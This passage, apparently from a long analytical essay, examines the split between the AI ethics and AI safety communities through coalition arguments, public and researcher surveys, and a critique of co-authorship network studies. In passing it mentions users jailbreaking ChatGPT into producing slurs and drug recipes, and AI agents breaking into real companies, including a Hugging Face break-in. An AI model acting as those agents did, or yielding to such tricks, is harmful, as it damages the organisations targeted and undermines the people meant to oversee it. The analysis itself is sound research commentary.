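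Some people in AI safety dislike the broad definition for the same reason. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently, and that stopping AI from killing everyone needs a different name from making banks' AI lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked people to name the specific problem they had in mind. Others feared that if safety came to include diversity and content moderation, conservatives would dismiss all of it, including measures against bioweapons, as "woke AI". Separate names would avoid that, but would also help a company claim to take safety seriously while ignoring everything outside its preferred definition.

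### Acting together for different reasons

People can also cooperate without merging their fields or settling what matters most. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued for this in a 2021 paper, borrowing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people accept the same practical measure without settling their deeper reasons for it. Judges do this when they agree on a verdict but disagree about legal philosophy. Stix and Maas proposed that researchers on both sides choose policy projects that would serve both, while keeping their own perspectives. Watermarks, which both sides wanted in 2023, are an example.

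Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is on the safety side, goes further and calls the two communities natural allies. He thinks their common opponents are the accelerationists. Recent politics gives this view some support. According to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund called Leading the Future, which campaigns against candidates who favour regulating AI. A candidate who wanted bias audits and one who wanted limits on superintelligence would both have reason to fear it.

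Häggström admits that people have proposed allying any two of the three camps (AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism) against the third. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens human existence, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Émile Torres groups AI safety with accelerationism because both have roots in the futurist movements that Torres and Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL. Torres expects safety advocates to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström once found this absurd, but he now concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and raced ahead anyway. Brockman's part in the political fund is further evidence for Torres's view.

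These groupings are compatible because each is based on a different question. LeCun and Mitchell agreed that the danger of extinction was not real. People in AI ethics and AI safety mostly agree that companies need to be restrained. Some safety advocates and most accelerationists agree that superintelligence would be wonderful if it worked as intended. Häggström's alliance can therefore hold on regulation but break down over what people want AI for.

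Trust between the two camps is a harder problem. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres puts the word "safety" in quotation marks and describes the publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as an apparently coordinated effort by TESCREAL supporters. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are themselves critical of such warnings, do not believe that anyone coordinated it. Häggström wants ethicists' help but does little to win them over when he suggests that they dismiss extinction partly because of identity politics or because they have repeated their jokes about science fiction too often. He more usefully suggests that safety advocates stop appealing to the interests of people who may live millions of years from now and simply say that everyone alive could be killed.

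Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more promising basis for cooperation. They accept neither longtermism nor existential risk from AI, but they still think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They cite a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned in 2019 that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Someone who fears an AI-designed virus and someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could both support this spending.

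Safety advocates disagree about how broad such a coalition should be. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for including the general public, even if the field has to give up some control over its message. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures suggest why a small movement would struggle. Many people express concern about AI when asked, but only about half a percent of Americans tell Gallup that AI or technology in general is the country's most important problem. But a larger movement is harder to control. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. The campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

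A very wide coalition may also agree on little. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* found that populists on the left and right were united in September 2026 by the belief that somebody should rein in AI. That belief is enough for a rally, but a bill would have to state which companies it covers and what they must stop doing.

### Objections to merging and cooperating

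Critics of AI safety have reason to fear that the better-funded safety community would absorb AI ethics. Shazeda Ahmed, who began studying the AI safety community with colleagues at Princeton in 2022, found that a growing number of its newcomers had no connection to effective altruism or longtermism. These newcomers still had to pass through institutions that people with those views had shaped. Ethics researchers who joined might likewise find that they could study discrimination only by presenting it as an early form of something worse. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some ethics researchers would cooperate if safety advocates first acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Some people in AI safety could accept that condition without changing their research.

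Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI laboratories combine their ethics and safety teams, so that people who study toxic language and people who study deception can learn from one another. But executives who want to cut a team can also call the cut a merger. Google told *Wired* that it had moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the ethicists gained or lost influence.

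Separate communities may also notice more dangers. Suppose each would overlook a particular danger 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would overlook it only 9% of the time. If the communities merged, and everyone read the same papers and competed for the same grants, that figure could rise towards 30%. But separation only helps if each community listens when the other finds something, and mutual contempt makes that unlikely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's "critical bridging" is an attempt to remove the contempt while keeping the communities independent, through joint work on shared problems that acknowledges real disagreements.

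The most serious objection is that people's reasons for addressing a risk sometimes affect what they do about it. People who agree about the risk of pandemics can still disagree about how to spend money on reducing it. If the danger is that a model will help somebody build a virus, one remedy is to train the model to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating this as an alignment problem and would rather strengthen society's defences. A government can do both, but money spent on one is not available for the other.

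Rules based on model size raise a similar conflict. Someone worried about catastrophe wants to regulate the most powerful models first, while someone worried about people being wrongly refused benefits wants to regulate any program that makes such decisions, however simple. A law that exempts small models seems sensibly targeted to the first person but useless to the second.

Both sides appear to want control over AI systems, but achieving it may divide them. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, users were tricking it into producing racist slurs and recipes for methamphetamine. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who responded that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it should join forces, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". Alexander added that nobody would get what they wanted until somebody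 solved this. He was right that the two sides share this problem, but the companies and their customers would be the first to have the solution. A company that can reliably stop its model from insulting people can also make it help a government watch its critics.

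## Experiments and surveys on what people and researchers worry about

The easiest version of the distraction argument to test holds that ordinary people care less about AI's present harms once they have heard about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the data. Other researchers have surveyed the people who build and study AI to find out whether fear of catastrophe is common among them or confined to a vocal few.

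### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to human existence, another about harms that AI already causes, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone and political slant would not differ between the groups.

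The first experiment took place on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

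The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third study, where the rise was 0.31 points and the evidence for it was weaker.

The distraction argument can be tested by looking at how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all the effects were zero. They therefore also report a stricter P value, adjusted for the number of tests.

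| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
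| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, so reading about extinction may, if anything, have made people slightly more worried about present harms. The exception is the impact rating in the second study, which dropped by 0.42 points. This was the largest of the seven changes, but it fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level after adjustment, and the third study did not reproduce it.

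The third study excludes an average fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not a smaller one. A fall of 0.2 points would result if one reader in five lowered the rating by a point and nobody else changed it. The P value of 0.45 means that the estimate of +0.11 lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.145. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.2 to +0.4.

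The second study's result lies well outside that interval. Its standard error can't be much above 0.15, so the two estimates differ by at least 2.5 times the standard error of the difference. Chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in a hundred comparisons, though such a gap is less surprising between the two results that differ most in a large set. The studies also differed in sample and design. Half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while participants in the third rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably call the evidence on impact mixed.

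Even a real fall in rated impact might not mean that people cared less, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate job losses as less significant by comparison. Participants in the third study also rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones. This is strange if they took the question literally, but perhaps they were allowing for how unlikely extinction seemed to them.

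### What the experiments leave open

Participants who were shown headlines read only five. By February 2024 many participants, including those in the group that read nothing, had probably already heard that AI might kill everyone, so the experiments measured the effect of hearing it a little more. They can't measure the effect of several years of such news. The headlines also appeared before any AI agents had broken into a real company, and warnings may be more persuasive now.

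Participants who rate risks also don't have to choose between them. They can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has to put one story on the front page. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks and to say whether they would support a petition for responsible AI. Both questions are closer to a choice, but the published test of distraction is based on the three ratings.

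The participants were members of the public, but much of the distraction argument concerns people with more power. The four effects that Swoboda and colleagues list in their reconstruction of the argument involve investors, executives, companies and political leaders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise interprets the experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals that leaves open whether distraction affects agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

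No other team seems to have published a replication by October 2026. Polls show that many people still worry about AI's present effects after years of warnings about extinction. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects in May 2026. But a poll can't show how worried they would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction, so the experiments matter despite their limits.

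### A student project and a campaigners' test

Daniel Friedrich ran a much smaller experiment in 2023 as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. He surveyed 82 students, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Those asked about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they gave more support to policies against it. Students who were more concerned about one subject also tended to be more concerned about the other, with a correlation of 0.28.

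This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi but adds little evidence. With 82 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Friedrich compared three measures in each direction, and only one of the six was significant. If the headings had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time.

Campaigners have run a test that does force people to choose between messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least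 compelling of four messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern catastrophe, did moderately well.

The test came from people at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But three messages are a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One slogan, about an AI therapist making someone doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, and three weak slogans could have lowered the average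 for existential risk.

The test also did not measure whether hearing one message makes people care less about another. People who had to choose usually chose something other than extinction, which makes it less likely that fear of extinction will displace the public's other concerns, as the business professor Ethan Mollick feared. But the fieldwork took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, and people may choose differently after a summer of such news. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners who fear extinction to talk about jobs and children, hoping that the resulting demand for regulation will also reduce the risk of extinction.

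### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the results of the latest round in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Of these, 2,052 (about 10%) answered, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The previous round had 2,778 respondents, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest one as the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

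The most quoted question is how likely progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a small group moves from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The mean suggests a more modest increase in concern.

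The question covers more than extinction, since a respondent might be thinking of a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. A 10% chance of catastrophe should also be treated with caution because it is a guess about something with no precedent, and AI Impacts' other results show how much wording can matter. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts says it is not clear why the two answers are 56 years apart.

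Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* with evidence from the 2023 round. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts paid participants so that people with no particular interest would reply too, and 95% of those who answered the first question reached the last page. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Strong fear of AI can't have drawn many of them to the survey, so the result is hard to dismiss as coming only from people already preoccupied with the subject. But the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to about 10% in the latest round, so the check needs repeating.

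Self-selection can have large effects elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, and the average answer was 50.5%. People who attend a discussion of existential risk are not typical of AI researchers, although small changes in wording and two more years of AI progress may also have raised the figure.

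Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher who opposed the 2023 pause letter, raised a different objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She said the 2023 survey left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace's evidence about which invitees replied doesn't address this, because Mitchell was asking who should have been invited. Mitchell herself was invited but ignored the email, as she usually does with strangers' requests for work. AI Impacts measures opinion in machine learning generally, so its figures shouldn't be taken to represent the views of people in AI ethics. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

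The 2023 round also asked how much concern people should have about eleven possible developments, including the spread of false information and worsening inequality. AI Impacts reported that at least a third of respondents thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern. Worry about other harms therefore remained common in the profession alongside fear of catastrophe, though these totals don't show whether the same individuals worried about both.

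### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked AI researchers to name a worry instead of estimating a probability. The team first published its results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Its further analysis, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk. The team calls this a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

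O'Donovan and colleagues collected names from recent papers in an online archive and wrote to 99,516 authors between 20 June and 22 July 2024, offering no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed the 4,260 who finished and had also ticked a consent box. They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started. Grace puts the rate at 4%, counting only the responses they analysed. She also criticises them for reporting no effort to reduce or measure bias in who replied. Most respondents worked at universities, and 81% were men.

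O'Donovan and colleagues sorted by hand 3,718 people's written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", placing each answer in up to three categories. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk had 3.4%.

That small figure is weak evidence of how many researchers fear extinction, because respondents could name only one top concern. Just 4.5% named bias in AI systems, the central subject of much AI ethics research, which doesn't mean the other 95% think it unimportant. The category of existential risk is also narrow. It excludes worries about keeping AI under human control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), human disempowerment (1.0%) and unspecified safety problems (1.6%), which were each counted separately. Together with existential risk, these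 come to 12% at most, and bias, inequality and privacy combined also come to about 12% at most.

O'Donovan and colleagues have stronger evidence for saying that no single issue dominates and that most researchers worry about what people will do with AI. One respondent wrote that they feared how people would use much "more 'stupid'" AI for their own benefit, not a rogue superintelligence. But malicious use is hard to classify as either an ethics or a safety concern, since it could mean a faked voice on the telephone or an engineered virus.

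The UCL survey and the AI Impacts survey are compatible. A researcher can put a 10% chance on human extinction and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because misinformation is already here or because extinction seems too remote to worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. But their own question doesn't show how much people worry about the harms they did not name. The results were very different when the UCL team let respondents tick any number of harms from a list. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime.

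The UK public had chosen the same top three harms as researchers in an official survey, so the two groups seem to agree more about harms than about benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

Researchers' worries also varied with their gender and their expectations of the technology. Bias was named by 8% of women and 4% of men. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Around 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable, while 2% named hype, compared with 10% of the doubters. This fits the idea that the two communities' different fears follow from a disagreement about what AI can become.

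More recent surveys still find researchers worried about both kinds of harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from around the world to prioritise the risks in a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see one another's views in between. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years without more safeguards. They worried most about dangerous AI capabilities and new weapons, but also gave high priority to false information and the concentration of power, which people in AI ethics have long studied.

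An October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the online publication Cybernews followed the summer's break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is too small to measure a change since 2024, but most respondents still saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society.

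### Whether researchers form two camps

Surveys can also help show whether people who hold one of a camp's beliefs usually hold the others, a question that writers who reject the division into two camps have left open. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses (about 10%). He asked how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

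Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and wanted advanced AI soon. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. But the clusters overlap a good deal. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone could sensibly hold both views by thinking the danger is real but exaggerated.

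All nine statements were about advanced AI and none covered discrimination, surveillance or labour, so these groups are also not the camps of AI ethics and AI safety. A respondent who thought catastrophic risks were overstated might have been a critic of biased software or an engineer with no interest in the social effects of AI. AI Impacts asked the same people about several kinds of harm, so an analysis of individual answers could show whether those who fear extinction care less about inequality.

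Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The concept underlies the argument that AI systems would seek power. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. However, the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that also funded the study.

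Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. The passages were Stuart Russell's explanation of why machines might not share human aims, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a dramatic account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article about misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. None had a clear effect. Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews, but only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Groups that small could reveal only a large change of mind, which five minutes of reading rarely produces.

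*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the interviews were about that subject, so the proportion is weak evidence about researchers in general. The concerns they raised most often were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, both of which critics of the AI companies have complained about for years. Academic researchers were more sceptical than those at the companies that AI would improve itself explosively.

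Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments made on Lex Fridman's long-running interview podcast into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. On extinction and on jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether comfort from a program is genuine human connection.

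If the pattern holds more widely, new evidence should narrow the dispute about extinction over time, at least among outside observers. But one podcast's guests are an unusual group, and Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists within each topic. They did not study people who accept both dangers but disagree about which to tackle first, and values are likely to matter more in that disagreement.

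Fieldwork can show how a community comes to share its priorities, which a questionnaire can't. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the forums, institutions and habits of AI safety for their 2024 paper "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety". O'Donovan and colleagues cite it for the claim that the field has prioritized existential, long-term and speculative risks over more immediate risks that fall unequally on people. A newcomer who has to pass through institutions shaped by effective altruists might care about discrimination but work on something else because it offers the training, prizes and jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would not detect this kind of distraction, since the researcher's concern need not change.

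## What published papers and co-authorship show

Publications are a better record than surveys of whom researchers work with and whether they discuss the other side's ideas. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller counted who had written papers with whom and concluded that the divide between AI ethics and AI safety is "not merely rhetorical but structural". In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined papers from both fields and found that more than 95% do not engage with the other field.

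### How Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers

Roytburg and Miller built their collection in four steps:

1. They gathered 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences. Four of these cover machine learning and five cover language processing. The other three are the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and SaTML, which is about secure and trustworthy machine learning.
2. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" and "worker surveillance". This left 11,831 papers that contained at least one of them.
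3. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
4. They labelled each remaining paper by its keywords. A paper with only safety keywords counted as safety, one with only ethics keywords as ethics, and one with both as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

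The language model was needed because keywords alone matched too many papers. In a trial on 225 papers, keywords wrongly classified 41% of irrelevant papers as safety and 56% as ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with nearly all of them.

The labels are less reliable than the filter because they still depend on keywords. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "copyright". A paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could therefore count as safety, or as mixed if its abstract also mentioned bias.

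By these labels, the collection has 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller then dropped everyone with only one paper, because they have too few links to analyse. Of the 4,564 who remained, 1,233 had published only on safety and 1,003 only on ethics. The other 2,328, or 51%, were mixed.

That number is surprisingly high for two communities that supposedly have little to do with each other. But one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, and people who publish a lot have more chances to use one, so the half who count as mixed do not necessarily belong to both communities.

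### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller linked any two researchers who had written at least one paper together. They found that 83.1% of these links joined members of the same community, a share known as homophily.

The figure means little without knowing what chance would produce. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors chose partners at random from among themselves, the share of same-side links would be

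(1,233/2,236)² + (1,003/2,236)² ≈ 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

About 17% of co-authorship links connect AI ethics and AI safety researchers, roughly a third of the 50% or so expected if researchers chose co-authors without considering which side they were on.

This calculation leaves out the mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller's seems to as well. They report that 73.5% of links involving a safety author, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author, are same-side links. So for every 100 links across the divide, there are about 277 between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors. Same-side links are then 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches their overall figure without counting any links to a third group. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have ignored the links of mixed authors or assigned each mixed author to one side. If they ignored them, "four in five collaborations" describes only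 the collaborations among half of the authors.

Under the study's stated labelling rule, a safety-only author and an ethics-only author could never have written a paper together, because its keywords would count towards both authors' labels and make at least one of them mixed. Yet 17% of the links connect the two groups, so the study must have used a looser rule for this measurement, which it does not explain.

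The labels also come from the same papers as the links, which inflates homophily. When two people write a safety paper together, both are then classed as more "safety", even if they chose each other for unrelated reasons. Studies of race and gender avoid this problem, since neither changes when somebody joins a project. For example, *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) compared co-authorship in computer science with random mixing. It found strong homophily among White, East Asian and Indian researchers but none by gender, although earlier studies had reported that men prefer to write with men. The findings may differ because the studies allowed for the structure of the network in different ways, and results of this kind can depend heavily on the comparison used.

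A fairer test for AI ethics and AI safety would label each pair of authors by the papers they wrote without each other. Some of the gap would probably remain, because the two communities mostly publish at different conferences. It would also help to know how often people in other neighbouring specialties, such as translation software and chatbots, write together. If their homophily is also around 80%, the gap between ethics and safety may be ordinary specialisation.

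Roytburg and Miller also built a network linking papers that share an author. Its homophily is lower, at 71.2%. More than half of the links that involve a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper, so many researchers write about both subjects, even if they do so with different colleagues.

### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between the two communities is fragile because it depends on a small number of well-connected people. To measure this, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors appear on 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, and Roytburg and Miller kept that wording in the version they published in July 2026, but what they measured was authors.)

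Any network with a few very well-connected members will produce a number like this, just as most journeys between small airports pass through a hub. Roytburg and Miller tested for that in two ways. When they kept every link but shuffled which authors were labelled "safety" and "ethics", the top 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains. When they kept each author's number of links but randomised whom the links led to, the figure was 77.0%.

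Most of the concentration therefore arises because some people have far more co-authors than others. The rest of the network's shape adds about nine percentage points, and the divide between ethics and safety adds fewer than two, a tiny but statistically significant amount. For the top 1% of authors, the divide adds about five points, bringing the total to 58.0%.

Their test of fragility does not support their claim either. They deleted the best-connected authors and reported that connectivity dropped much faster than in the randomised networks. But after 200 deletions, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% had fallen by 37 percentage points in the real network, by 39 with shuffled labels and by 59 with randomised links. They also report that the chains controlled by the top 1% "vanish entirely" after 100 deletions. The top 1% is about 46 people, so they had deleted all of them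 by then, and these chains also vanished in both randomised networks.

Another result better supports the idea that a few important go-betweens connect the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so prominent researchers seem to work across the divide more often than others.

They also measured how many pairs of authors a short chain can connect:

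| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics author and a safety author are connected within five steps in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller take this shortfall as confirmation of a schism, but two ethics authors are even less likely to be connected within five steps. Pairs from the same community average 19.3%, also below 21.5%, perhaps because the mixed authors, whom this comparison leaves out, are the best connected. Pairs of one ethics author and one safety author are the least connected of all only at three steps. On this evidence, AI ethics is a loose collection of groups, some of which are closer to safety researchers than to one another.

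### What counts as AI safety research

This network only partly matches the group of people who quarrelled in 2023, because Roytburg and Miller looked only at conferences, while much AI safety research appears first as preprints, company reports or posts on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *What holds AI safety together?* draws on those forums, social media and expert reading lists to capture what practitioners themselves regard as the canon. Its collection contains 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. A collection like that will include more people who fear a catastrophe, and fewer who just want a more reliable image classifier, than a conference sample.

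How a review selects papers can decide its answer in advance. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the common belief that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. The search ended on 1 November 2023. From nearly 2,800 candidates, they kept 383 that gave safety as a motive and offered lessons beyond a single application.

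Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a program learn badly. Other large groups dealt with systems that nobody can monitor properly and systems whose designers specified the wrong requirements. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They concluded that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and nuclear plants safer, and that defining it by existential risk shuts out people who work on it for other reasons.

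Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is convincing as a description of peer-reviewed engineering, but it is less informative about the community behind the extinction statement. "Robust" is a standard term in statistics, and many people who use it have probably never thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the forums and most preprints, where discussion of existential risk is most common. Their review does show that an engineer can do safety research without accepting anything Nick Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, and critics who treat the whole field as longtermist are mistaken about those engineers.

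### Four ways of treating the other field

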